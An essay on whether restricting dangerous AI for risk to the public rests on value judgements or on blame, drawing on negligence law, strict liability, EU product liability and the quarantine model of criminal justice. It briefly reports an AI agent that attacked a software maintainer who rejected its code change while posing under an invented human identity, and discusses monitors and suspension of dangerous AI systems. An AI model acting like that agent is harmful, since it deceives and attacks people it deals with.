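# Risk to the public as a basis for restricting dangerous AI: facts, value judgements and blame

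## Two reasons to restrict a technology: its danger and someone's fault

Governments restrict technologies for two broad reasons. One is that someone behaved badly, such as a company that hid its test results or kept selling a product it knew was broken. The other is that the technology is dangerous, regardless of who made it or how careful they were. Both reasons appear in arguments over artificial intelligence (AI). People who favour the appeal to danger often call it more objective, because it doesn't require finding anyone at fault.

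A regulator might order a developer to withdraw an AI model that can find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. The reason could be the developer's carelessness, if it skipped security tests it had promised so that it could release the model on time. But the order could also be based on what a stranger could do with the model, even if the developer had done everything anyone could have wanted.

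The same order against the same model has different consequences depending on the reason for it. If the reason is carelessness, a rival that holds an identical copy and tested it properly can go on selling it, and the developer can plead an excuse, for example that a testing contractor lied to it. If the reason is danger, the rival has to withdraw its copy too, and excuses are irrelevant. The order should also lapse once software makers have patched the flaws, even if the developer is still careless.

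### Hazard, risk, value and blame

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely that harm is. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The model above is the same hazard on a disconnected computer as on the open internet, but the risk is very different. People usually multiply probability by severity, which makes a 1% chance of a hundred deaths equal to one certain death, though not everyone accepts that. Risk to the public is risk to people in general, as distinct from the system's owner or its willing users.

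A value judgement is a judgement about what matters, how much it matters, or what is acceptable, where the facts alone do not settle the answer. The claim that the model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a hospital from 1% to 2% is factual, even if nobody can establish it with confidence. It is a value judgement to say that faster software repair does not justify this increase.

Blame-like judgements are a narrower class. They are value judgements about an agent, and they come in five forms:

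- fault: the developer fell short of the care it owed to others;
- intent: it meant the harm, or built the model for people who did;
- responsibility for a harm: it must answer for what happened, which is more than having been among the causes;
- character: it is the kind of company that cuts corners;
- desert: it deserves a fine or the loss of its licence.

Culpability means being at fault in a way that justifies blame, whether through intent, recklessness (knowingly disregarding a danger) or negligence (failing to take reasonable care). How serious the fault must be depends on what the blame is for. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that retributive blame, the kind that makes punishment deserved, requires at least gross negligence. Danaher also distinguishes between causing a harm, being to blame for it and having to bear the consequences. These usually coincide in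 human cases. For example, a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian caused the injury, is to blame for it, and must pay compensation and go to prison. Much of the legal trouble with AI arises because the three no longer coincide.

### Fault as a sum about risk

Judging negligence already involves calculating risk. The best-known statement of this is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines badly. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because its attendant had left twenty-one hours before the lines gave way. The court had to decide whether the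 owner had been negligent in looking after its own barge, which would reduce the damages it could recover.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Suppose the developer of the security model leaves out a $1 million safeguard that would have prevented a 1% chance of a $200 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million. That is twice the cost of the safeguard, so leaving it out is negligent. If the safeguard cost $3 million, leaving it out would not be negligent, although the public would face the same expected loss. Nor would it be negligent to leave out a $1 million safeguard that only lowered the chance of the loss from 1% to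 0.6%. That safeguard would reduce the expected loss by 0.4% of $200 million, or $800,000, which is less than it costs.

The two grounds therefore overlap, because a court that uses this formula must estimate a risk and weigh it before it can find fault. But judging a risk does not require finding fault, since calculating P × L involves no view about the developer.

The weighing, too, depends on value judgements. Somebody has to decide which losses go into L and how much a death counts. B requires similar decisions. Hand counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden of precaution, remarking that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and freedom has no market price. The formula also treats a dollar of the developer's money as equal to a dollar of a stranger's loss. On the same facts, a court that gave strangers' losses double weight would require the $3 million safeguard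 after all, because the expected loss would then count as $4 million.

In the barge case, fault added the question of excuse to the calculation. The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours unless the bargee had some excuse for being away, and it took the bargee's made-up story as evidence that he had none. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A good excuse, such as the bargee being in hospital, might have changed the verdict on the owner, but the barge would have filled with water just as quickly.

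### Paying for harm without being at fault

Strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused even if no one was at fault, falls between the two grounds. It is a weaker measure than the regulator's order because it does not by itself take anything off the market, but it shows which judgements remain when a court no longer needs to find that anyone misbehaved.

In the United States the usual reference is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its rule, as Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets it out, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity must pay for the resulting harm even after taking the utmost care. Blasting and the production of atomic energy are standard examples. Courts weigh six factors:

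1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is out of common use;
5. whether it is unsuited to the place where it goes on;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is enough, and a court need not find all six. Most courts begin with the third, because ordinary negligence law applies if reasonable care would have dealt with the risk.

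None of these factors concerns what the defendant intended or did wrong. The third mentions care, but a court can decide whether care could eliminate the risk without knowing whether this defendant took any. An activity's value to the community is still a value judgement, which measuring the blast radius cannot settle. The factors on common use and place depend on what people in a neighbourhood have come to tolerate.

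The same weighing of an activity's value against its danger can lead to liability without fault or to a finding of fault, depending on how unfavourable the result is. According to a comment in the Restatement, which Henson cites, merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk.

Henson applies the factors to an AI tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their needs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, it passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it chose. Henson concludes that the tool may well count as abnormally dangerous, and would drop the factors on common use and place for AI generally. The example is doubtful. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), notes that the researchers who found the bias recommended mitigating it and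 did not call for abandoning the tool. They advised choosing more carefully what the algorithm predicts. If that would fix most of the problem, the third factor favours negligence. Henson's proposal to drop two factors also shows that whoever picks the list makes a value judgement before any court has looked at a case.

The European Union has gone further for products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 law continues to govern older ones. Member states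 must write the directive into national law by the same date, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many of them were making little progress.

Liability then depends on whether the product is "defective", meaning that it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call for an "objective analysis" of the safety that the general public, rather than any particular person, is entitled to expect. This analysis is objective in that it disregards an individual buyer's hopes, but it can hardly be free of value judgements. A survey could establish how much safety people do expect from a chatbot, but a judge has to decide how much they are entitled to expect.

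Other parts of the directive contain similar value judgements. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own. The hospital tool might well fall outside the directive for that reason. Victims also bear the risk of unknowable dangers by default, because a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The defence is close to an excuse, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant.

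The unpredictability of AI is a weaker defence for a manufacturer here than it would be in a negligence case. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The reasons given for strict liability concern fairness between groups of people. The Parliament and Council speak of a "fair apportionment of risk", and the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the aim since 1985 as a fair balance between the interests of consumers and producers. Producers dispute the balance, but making manufacturers bear a loss because they are better placed to bear it does not accuse them of wrongdoing. Strict liability is therefore good evidence that a legal system can, at least on paper, act on value judgements about danger without blaming anyone.

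### Why AI pushes lawmakers towards risk

A finding of fault requires a person or company whose conduct fell short, and with AI it is often hard to identify one. Kaminski gives the example of a recruitment system that screens out disabled applicants. The fault could lie with the developer, or with the employer who uses the system and offers no reasonable accommodation. Rules about risk avoid this question by aiming the remedy at the system itself. Kaminski lists other reasons scholars have recommended such rules: opaque systems make it hard to trace causes after the event, programmers often cannot foresee what a system will do, expert evidence is expensive, and many of the harms are slow to appear. Regulation before the event avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to work out who caused what.

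Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think the difficulty is more fundamental than missing evidence. They begin with familiar obstacles, including the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. They add that an AI system lacks the capacities that accountability requires, since nobody can imprison it and it cannot feel remorse. From fifteen papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up twenty conditions under which accountability cannot be achieved. They found seventeen of these in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own). An OpenClaw agent had attacked a volunteer maintainer of a software project after he rejected its proposed code change. The agent had been working under an invented human identity and its operator could not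 be identified, so the program was the only visible culprit.

The researchers chose this one incident because it was striking, and they scored it with their own checklist. It cannot show how common such cases are. It also mixes two kinds of obstacle to accountability. The program's lack of remorse is a fact about the program itself, but the operator's anonymity results from the rules for running agents, and a registration requirement might change it. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this, since they claim that no effort will produce accountability while the arrangement of actors, systems and institutions stays as it is.

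Writers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs and no one is a fit subject of blame. Danaher divides the gap into two parts, compensation and retribution. Strict liability or an insurance fund can close the first part, because victims need money and the law can make someone pay without finding them at fault. On retribution, Danaher cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, which an insurance fund cannot give them. Danaher argues that they will find none when the harm comes from a highly autonomous machine, since the machine is unfit for blame and its makers did not control what it did. If Danaher is right, people will still want to blame someone after the law moves from fault to risk, and they may bring that wish to whatever the law does instead.

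A fair objection to the idea of a gap is that a company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable can be blamed for that choice, even if it could not foresee the particular harm. Kaminski reports the observation that programmers may want their systems to produce decisions they did not foresee, and that sellers advertise this as a benefit. The Restatement's comment about activities not worth their risk would also apply to such a company. The gap explains why lawmakers consider fault an awkward tool for AI, but it does not show that nobody is ever at fault.

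European politicians are still arguing over who should be responsible for harm caused by AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have sharpened the dispute, including over harm during testing, and that the withdrawal of a separate AI Liability Directive left gaps. By late October, members of the European Parliament had split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

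Kaminski's main argument is that choosing risk regulation over other legal tools is not neutral. Risk regulation considers harms in aggregate and in advance, so a benefit to many people can obscure severe injuries to a few, and harms that are easy to count get more attention than those that are not. Regulators have often calculated acceptable exposure for an average person who was in practice an adult white man. Risk regulation also tends to assume that the technology will be used and needs fixing, when not using it might be better, and it can make policy decisions look technical.

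In a student paper, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) borrows a list of tasks that no risk-based regulator can avoid from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The list begins with deciding who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and experiments can't settle either question. All this strongly supports the view that regulating by risk involves values, but it gives no support to the view that it involves blame. One of Kaminski's complaints about the language of risk is that it draws attention away from culprits.

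### Three claims

Three positions are now on the table, and the withdrawn security model helps to keep them apart.

The first is that risk is value-free. If so, two regulators who had the same evidence about the model and made no errors would have to issue the same order, whatever their politics. The Hand formula and the two liability regimes already make this hard to believe of the decision to restrict. It is more plausible for the narrower step of estimating how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

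The second is that judgements of risk depend on values but not on blame. The two regulators could disagree because one tolerates more danger in exchange for faster software repair, or cares more about who would bear the losses. But neither would need to know whether the developer had been careful, honest or malicious, except where that helps predict what will happen next. A company that lied about its last safety test may be more likely to leave the next flaw unrepaired, and a regulator can use the lie as evidence of that without blaming anyone.

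The third is that judgements of risk involve blame, which could be true in two ways. The link might be logical, so that calling something an unacceptable risk to the public already implies that some agent is at fault or deserves the restriction. Or it might come from how people think and how institutions work. In that case the concept of risk is free of blame, but a regulator who learns that the developer skipped its tests raises its estimate of the model's danger by more than this evidence justifies. An argument about concepts could refute the logical version without refuting the psychological one.

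## Conceptual argument: the comparison with quarantine

Quarantine is the usual example of restricting someone without blaming them. A health authority can confine a traveller who has cholera without thinking he did anything wrong. If the authority's reasoning is coherent, judging someone an unacceptable danger to the public doesn't by itself imply that they are at fault.

In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, the philosophers Pereboom and Caruso extend this reasoning to violent criminals. These are the people others most want to blame, so they are a hard test of whether danger alone can justify a restriction. Critics have found several places where the theory seems to depend on judgements of responsibility after all.

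### From disease carriers to dangerous offenders

Pereboom and Caruso argue that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, so nobody has the kind of free will needed for "basic desert". Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Retributivists justify punishment by basic desert, so anyone who rejects it needs another reason to lock up a murderer.

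Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, states the alternative in four steps:

1. Criminals are not morally responsible for their actions in the basic desert sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in this or any other sense, for having caught them.
3. The state may still quarantine carriers in some cases, because people have a right to protect themselves and to prevent harm to others.
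4. For similar reasons, detaining a dangerous criminal could be as legitimate as quarantining a carrier, even if he is not responsible for his crimes in the basic desert sense.

The first step is controversial, but the comparison does not depend on it. If the state may confine a blameless carrier, then blame is not necessary for confinement, even if murderers do deserve blame. In *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity*, Elzein (2025) defends treating crime as a public health problem while remaining more optimistic than Pereboom and Caruso about basic desert.

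The third step rests on a right of self-defence and defence of others. It would have been simpler to say that quarantine does more good than harm, but a theory that only adds up benefits might also allow the police to frame an innocent person in order to prevent a riot. Self-defence has narrower bounds. Caruso, in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, sets them out in a "conflict resolution principle". When there is a significant threat to public health and safety, the state may limit a person's liberty only if:

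- the right of self-defence and the prevention of harm to others support it;
- the restriction responds to the danger that this person poses, and not to some unrelated danger;
- it is the least restrictive measure that will protect the public.

The last condition is the principle of least infringement, under which the severity of a restriction depends on how dangerous someone is, not how guilty. Pereboom and Caruso compare running a stop sign to having a common cold. A cold puts others at some risk but hardly justifies quarantine, and likewise a modest fine is enough for the driver. They would at most monitor a persistent shoplifter. They would detain a serial rapist indefinitely if he remained a threat and could not be rehabilitated, but they see no justification for making his life any worse than safety requires.

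The state also has duties to the people it confines. Society benefits from a cholera patient's loss of liberty, which she did nothing to deserve, so fairness requires society to spend what it reasonably can on making her safe for release. Pereboom and Caruso think society must do the same for offenders through rehabilitation. Caruso's *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior* also requires that the benefit to society exceed the burden on those in quarantine.

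Prevention comes first. Health authorities need quarantine only when they have failed to stop an outbreak. Similarly, a state that detains dangerous people should also address the poverty, addiction and untreated mental illness that lead to crime.

### Detention before a crime and without an end date

If danger is the reason for detaining someone, the state seems to have just as good a reason to detain a dangerous person who has committed no crime, and a reason to hold him for as long as he stays dangerous. The legal philosopher Michael Corrado, himself a sceptic about free will, rejects the quarantine theory on these grounds.

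Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, explains that the United States already detains two groups of people who have committed no crime: those whose mental illness leaves them unable to understand or obey the law, and those who clearly show a current intention to do harm. Corrado fears that the quarantine theory would extend detention far beyond these groups, and points to how Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used similar powers.

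Caruso responds to the worry about long detention by proposing a cap of around twenty years, like Norway's. The state could extend detention beyond that only in exceptional cases, and would have to prove at regular intervals that the person was still a threat. Caruso adds that basing punishment on desert has not kept sentences short, since one in seven prisoners in the United States is serving a life sentence or a term longer than they can expect to live.

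This is a good reply to anyone who thinks retributivism protects prisoners better, but the theory still allows indefinite detention. Caruso accepts that the extensions could continue for the rest of a man's life if he remains as dangerous after twenty years of detention as he was at the start.

Caruso gives several reasons against detaining people who have committed no crime: liberty matters, governments would probably misuse the power, screening people for violent tendencies is invasive, and the available tests produce many false positives. Caruso also borrows the idea of a "presumption of harmlessness", which protects such people from preventive detention just as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment.

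Extreme cases are an exception. Suppose someone has drugged a man against his will, and the drug makes it almost certain that he will murder at least one person in the coming week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring alone to work. Almost everybody would detain him for the week, even retributivists, who can't say he deserves it.

Several of these reasons would weaken if prediction improved. Pereboom and Caruso imagine a case in which a future brain scan shows that a person is virtually certain to commit rape and murder, and neither treatment nor monitoring would help. They say their theory would "perhaps" support detaining the person, though they think the danger of misuse might outweigh the gain in safety in many societies.

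Corrado's own proposal, which he calls "correction", would avoid the problem by allowing the state to detain competent adults only for crimes or clear intentions to commit them. Terms would be short, harsh and fixed in advance, and the state would pay prisoners for their lost liberty. Corrado believes that rational, informed people would choose this system over quarantine. Lemos doubts it, because few people would ever be in quarantine, conditions there would be comfortable, and the public would be better protected from crime. Someone who fears the state more than criminals will side with Corrado, but others may not. Better crime statistics would inform that choice but couldn't settle it, because it also depends on how much liberty a person is willing to risk for safety.

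### Who counts as innocent

Caruso has said that self-defence doesn't permit the state to confine innocent people, because they pose no threat. McCormick (2023), in *Comments on Gregg Caruso’s Rejecting Retributivism*, finds this puzzling because if nobody ever deserves blame, everyone is innocent, including people who have committed violent crimes. If the state may detain them, it is unclear why it may not also detain people who probably will commit such crimes but haven't yet. McCormick suspects that the usual ban on harming innocent people depends on the idea that they have done nothing to deserve it, and Caruso can't appeal to that idea.

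McCormick presents this as half of a dilemma. A state that puts prevention above everything threatens the dignity of people who might offend. But if it only makes the present system more humane, it may fail victims. She imagines a student convicted of sexually assaulting another student. A judge might decide that he has learned his lesson from the trial and is no longer dangerous. The principle of least infringement then seems to require letting him go.

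*Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons* (Caruso, 2023) answers the question about innocence with a second meaning of the word, in which a person is innocent if they are "not causally responsible for intentionally committing a crime". If Fred shot Bertrand and Sally didn't, Sally is innocent in this sense, and confining her protects nobody.

The definition works for Sally, but it can't explain why the state may confine some people who have committed no crime but not others. The cholera patient hasn't intentionally committed a crime either, yet the theory starts from the claim that the state may confine her. Sally goes free because she isn't a threat, so calling her innocent adds nothing to the argument. Someone who has done nothing yet but is likely to kill is, like the patient, both innocent in Caruso's second sense and dangerous.

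Caruso therefore needs another way to protect that person, and uses "reasons-responsiveness", the capacity to understand reasons and act on them. In this later account, detaining the drugged man is justified both because he is almost certain to kill and because the drug has taken this capacity away. On this view, if competent people can still respond to reasons, the state should not confine them until they commit a crime.

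Caruso replies that offenders like the student often repeat their crimes, citing a study of college campuses in which serial perpetrators committed more than 87% of the alcohol-involved sexual assaults. The theory would therefore probably support detaining him, and could also support banning him from the victim's college. But if he were no longer a danger, it would offer no reason to detain him. Caruso accepts this and denies that victims have a right to see offenders suffer. A system based only on danger therefore does not satisfy the wish to find a culpable wrongdoer, which Danaher expects people to feel when autonomous machines cause harm.

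### What the state owes and what it must prove

Saul Smilansky, another philosopher of free will, argues that no society could afford to put the quarantine theory into practice. If nobody deserves to lose their liberty, he says, the state should compensate everyone it confines by making their confinement as delightful as possible, an arrangement he calls "funishment".

Pereboom and Caruso reply that someone who rejects basic desert has to reject it for compensation too, so prisoners don't deserve luxury any more than they deserve suffering. They argue that the state should treat prisoners no worse than safety requires and give them a chance at a fulfilling life, which costs much less than a five-star hotel.

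This deals with Smilansky's argument as stated, but the cholera case suggests another argument for a similar conclusion. Pereboom and Caruso say that society owes the patient medical care because it benefits from her loss of liberty. The same reasoning seems to cover her lost wages. They limit the duty to what is "within reasonable bounds", and setting those bounds requires a value judgement about how to share the cost of safety.

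Philosophers also disagree about how sure the state must be that it is justified in confining people. Caruso has argued that punishment does such serious harm that its justification should be established beyond reasonable doubt, and that retributivism fails this test because it depends on a disputed view of free will. Corrado (2019) used the same demand to criticise quarantine theories in *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof*. Shaw (2024) argues in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation* that anyone who wants to replace punishment with other severe forms of coercion must meet the same standard.

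Caruso argued that quarantine is exempt from the standard of justification for punishment, because it isn't punishment and the state foresees but doesn't intend the harm to the people it confines. Shaw agrees that it isn't punishment, since the state would confine people despite the hardship this causes, not in order to cause it. But she thinks the standard should depend mainly on how severe the measure is. Otherwise a retributivist would need overwhelming grounds for a fine, while Caruso could justify decades of detention on weaker ones.

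Shaw also rejects the claim about intention. Suppose Albert pays Brian to lock up his rival Charlie for ten years, and Brian makes the cell as pleasant as he can. Brian may regret Charlie's suffering, but he can't say he merely foresaw the loss of liberty, because that is what Albert paid him to cause.

This high standard applies to the moral case for acting, which can be very strong even when the harm is unlikely. Shaw argues, for example, that if pressing a button carried a 10% risk of destroying the world, using force to stop people pressing it would be justified beyond reasonable doubt.

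Shaw thinks the quarantine theory can probably meet the standard, and she doesn't intend any of this as an attack on it. Her reason is the difference between harming a person to remove a threat he himself poses ("eliminative" harm) and using him to deal with something else ("manipulative" harm). Someone who snaps off a dead branch that is about to poke her in the eye has removed a threat, but if she then uses the branch to knock down something out of reach, she is using it as a tool. Locking up an attacker to stop his attacks is like the first case, while locking him up to frighten other people is closer to the second and much harder to justify.

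Shaw's argument is convincing, and it matters for any restriction based on risk. A government doesn't need less justification for coercing people just because it has stopped blaming them.

### Are "threat", "innocent" and "proportionate" words of blame?

One way to tell whether a decision rests on hidden blame is to ask whether a good excuse would change it. A good excuse could have changed the decision about the barge owner in *Carroll Towing*, because the court was deciding whether the owner was at fault.

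Corrado observes that states don't quarantine people with HIV when the threat of punishment is enough to control its spread. Caruso replies that carriers can prevent transmission by taking precautions, so quarantine would be more restrictive than necessary. But it could be justified for a carrier who refused to take them, as it could for "Typhoid Mary", a cook with typhoid who refused to wash her hands or give up cooking. Under the theory, her refusal matters only as evidence of what she will do next, not as a fault. A second cook who couldn't follow the same instructions because she had lost her memory would have an excellent excuse, but her customers would be in as much danger, and the theory would support the same restriction if nothing milder worked.

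Calling something a "threat" does involve a different judgement, about who poses the threat. The typhoid reaches the customers through the cook, but also through the restaurant that keeps employing her. Self-defence is usually directed at whoever is about to do the harm. That person is easy to identify when an attacker has a knife, but harder to identify when many people contribute to the harm, as they usually do with AI.

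Retributivists consider a sanction proportionate when it matches the wrong, which requires a ranking of guilt, whereas Caruso matches it to the danger, which requires a ranking of harms and of liberties. Somebody has to decide, for example, how many broken bones justify a year of confinement, and evidence about injuries can't settle that. The decision is a value judgement, but not one about the offender's conduct or character.

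"Innocent" comes closest to blame, because Caruso's definition includes intent. Pereboom and Caruso also keep a forward-looking kind of blame, which means confronting wrongdoers in order to protect others, improve the wrongdoers and reconcile them with their victims. They use it to explain why the state should treat the guilty differently from the innocent. Their full theory of criminal justice therefore includes judgements about wrongdoing, but the argument from quarantine to confinement does not require them.

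Caruso's appeal to reasons-responsiveness is a judgement about a kind of responsibility other than blame. If two men are equally likely to kill, the competent one may keep his liberty for longer, because Caruso respects his ability to govern himself. If the appeal were hidden blame, the competent man should lose his liberty sooner, since he would be more to blame for a killing.

Elzein helps explain how someone can value that ability while rejecting desert. She separates deserving blame from "taken responsibility", the willingness and ability to commit oneself to doing something. A child can take responsibility for feeding a hamster even though nobody thinks she would deserve to suffer for forgetting. Elzein argues that treatment becomes dehumanising when it needlessly denies people the chance to take responsibility, and that giving up retribution doesn't have this effect.

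### When the dangerous thing is software

Most objections to confining dangerous people don't apply when a regulator withdraws an AI model. Software doesn't normally have rights, so it has no liberty to lose and no claim to be presumed harmless. Testing it before it has done any harm doesn't invade its privacy, and wrongly judging it dangerous doesn't imprison anyone.

Quarantine places the burden on the person who poses the danger, whereas restricting a dangerous AI model places it on the people who sell or use the model. If a regulator withdraws a model that finds security flaws, the developer loses its sales and a hospital loses a tool it was using to protect its computers.

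The hospital is like the employer of a quarantined cook, who loses the cook's work although he endangers nobody. Self-defence against the cook gives the state no right to harm her employer. His loss is a side effect, and the state has to count it when deciding whether the quarantine does more good than harm. Banning whole classes of customers because a few of them might launch attacks is harder to defend in this way. It restricts harmless people because of a danger that others pose, which Caruso's second condition rules out for confinement. Losing access to software is much less serious than confinement, so such a ban might still be fair, but it would need a justification other than self-defence against the people it restricts.

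If the duties in the quarantine theory applied to software, developers and users would have several claims against the regulator. The principle of least infringement would require the regulator to consider milder measures before withdrawing a model, such as disabling its most dangerous functions or allowing sales only to customers whom the developer has checked. The regulator would also have to review a withdrawal order regularly and lift it once the danger had passed. The counterpart of the duty to rehabilitate would be a duty to tell the developer what would make the model safe and to test the repaired version promptly.

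Whether to compensate those who lose money because of a restriction is a harder question. Corrado supports paying prisoners by comparing them to landowners whose land the state takes for a public purpose. As Lemos explains the comparison, the landowners aren't at fault, so it is only fair to pay them. A developer's claim to the same treatment is weaker, because a field taken for a road was harmless and the AI model is not. The developer also chose to build the model and hoped to profit from it, while the cholera patient didn't choose her infection. As with strict liability, this can be a reason to leave the loss with the developer without blaming it. In practice, though, people can easily move from saying that a company should bear its own losses to saying that it brought them on itself, which is blame. Users have a stronger claim to compensation, since many of them neither created the danger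 nor profited from it.

### If an AI system had rights

The comparison with quarantine would be closer if the AI system had rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) examine this possibility under United States law in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They respond to critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who fear that rights for AI would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon don't think that current systems qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building any that would, but they ask what the law should do if such systems existed.

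Their answer depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. They assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continue existing, which deletion would violate. If someone stored the system's current state and its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), suspension would only restrict the system's liberty, which the law already does to people in quarantine. If suspension is enough to protect the public, the requirement to use the least restrictive means favours it over deletion.

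Alexander and Simon argue that suspension would harm an AI person less than detention harms a human being, who has to live through it and grows older. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep. This comparison seems to understate the harm of a long suspension, because a system that wakes after ten years may find its projects obsolete and the people it worked with gone. They do recognise that permanent suspension amounts to deletion.

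Alexander and Simon propose different procedures for danger and for wrongdoing. In the preventive procedure, a trusted monitoring system without rights of its own would suspend an AI person that showed certain signs of risk. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended system would be unconscious, so an agent it had chosen beforehand would speak for it. Reviews would continue at set intervals, and they suggest that the government should have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the system safe. Retraining would take the place of medical treatment.

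The reactive procedure would apply after an AI person had done serious harm. The AI person would be suspended immediately and then tried, with a higher burden of proof because the punishment might include permanent alteration or deletion. Fault is relevant only in this procedure, so a system could be suspended for years under the preventive procedure without anyone finding that it had done wrong.

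Alexander and Simon are cautious about acting on predicted danger, which they say may be the most controversial part of their proposal. American authorities have used risk scores for reoffending and have confined sex offenders for longer because of what they might do in future. Alexander and Simon treat these practices as precedents but describe them as controversial and call for much more research. They also doubt that a merely predicted risk would clearly justify deletion.

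Their definition of a person makes the problem easier. They suggest that an AI system should count as a person only if it is robustly inclined to act morally and can keep promises, and that systems nobody can align with human values probably wouldn't qualify. Many of the most dangerous systems would then have no rights to weigh against public safety. The difficult cases would be systems that qualified and later became dangerous, or that seemed trustworthy when they weren't.

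### How much danger is enough

The comparison with quarantine shows that a state can coherently restrict someone who deserves no blame. The objections don't overturn this; they concern what else the state must respect when it does so. But the comparison doesn't settle how much danger justifies a restriction. Caruso asks how likely and how serious a threat must be before the state may limit someone's liberty, and says the question is hard to answer in the abstract.

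Least infringement can't settle that question either. Under this principle, a regulator should choose the mildest measure that gives adequate protection, but somebody first has to decide what is adequate. Suppose, as before, that the security model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a hospital from 1% to 2%. Monitoring its customers would reduce the chance to 1.5%, selling only to customers the developer has checked would reduce it to 1.1%, and withdrawing the model would return it to 1%. A regulator following the principle correctly would choose monitoring if it tolerates a 1.5% chance, customer checks if it tolerates 1.2%, and withdrawal if it accepts no increase at all.

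Most examples in this debate are extreme, so they offer little help in choosing between the positions. Hardly anyone would quarantine a person with a cold or release a man who was virtually certain to commit murder within the week. A regulator deciding about an AI model will usually face a danger somewhere in between, and will often be unsure how large it is.

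## Conceptual argument: precaution and how much proof to require

A regulator that can't tell how large a danger is can wait for better evidence or act without it. Precautionary principles permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. West German environmental policy made the idea prominent in the 1970s, and the many versions that now exist differ greatly in what they require.

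Governments adopted one of the mildest versions of the precautionary principle in 1992, in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Six years later, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went much further. Their version says that precautions should be taken when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

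### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that versions of the principle share a structure. If an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, then a certain remedy should follow. Whoever writes a version has to choose the harm, the level of evidence and the remedy, and facts alone can't settle any of these choices.

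Chemicals that affect hormones show why harm is hard to define. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (Elliott, 2019) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency in the mid-1990s defined an "endocrine disruptor" as anything from outside the body that interferes with its hormones. The European Union and the World Health Organization counted only substances whose hormonal effects damage health. A chemical that shifts hormone levels without causing any known illness is therefore a disruptor only under the American definition. Somebody has to decide whether a shift measured in a laboratory is bad enough to act on.

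How much evidence to require is just as open a question. In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress, with "a high degree of confidence", that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Many colleagues thought it was too early to say so. Elliott explains that Hansen and these colleagues disagreed about how much evidence the conclusion needed. Hansen thought the stakes were too high for more "waffling", while one critic feared that a cool decade would discredit climate policy.

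A precaution could be a warning label, monitoring, a delay or a ban. Choosing among them means deciding how much of an activity's benefit to give up for a given amount of safety. The Rio Declaration leaves this to a judgement of what is "cost-effective".

These are all value judgements, but a regulator can make them without knowing who makes the chemical.

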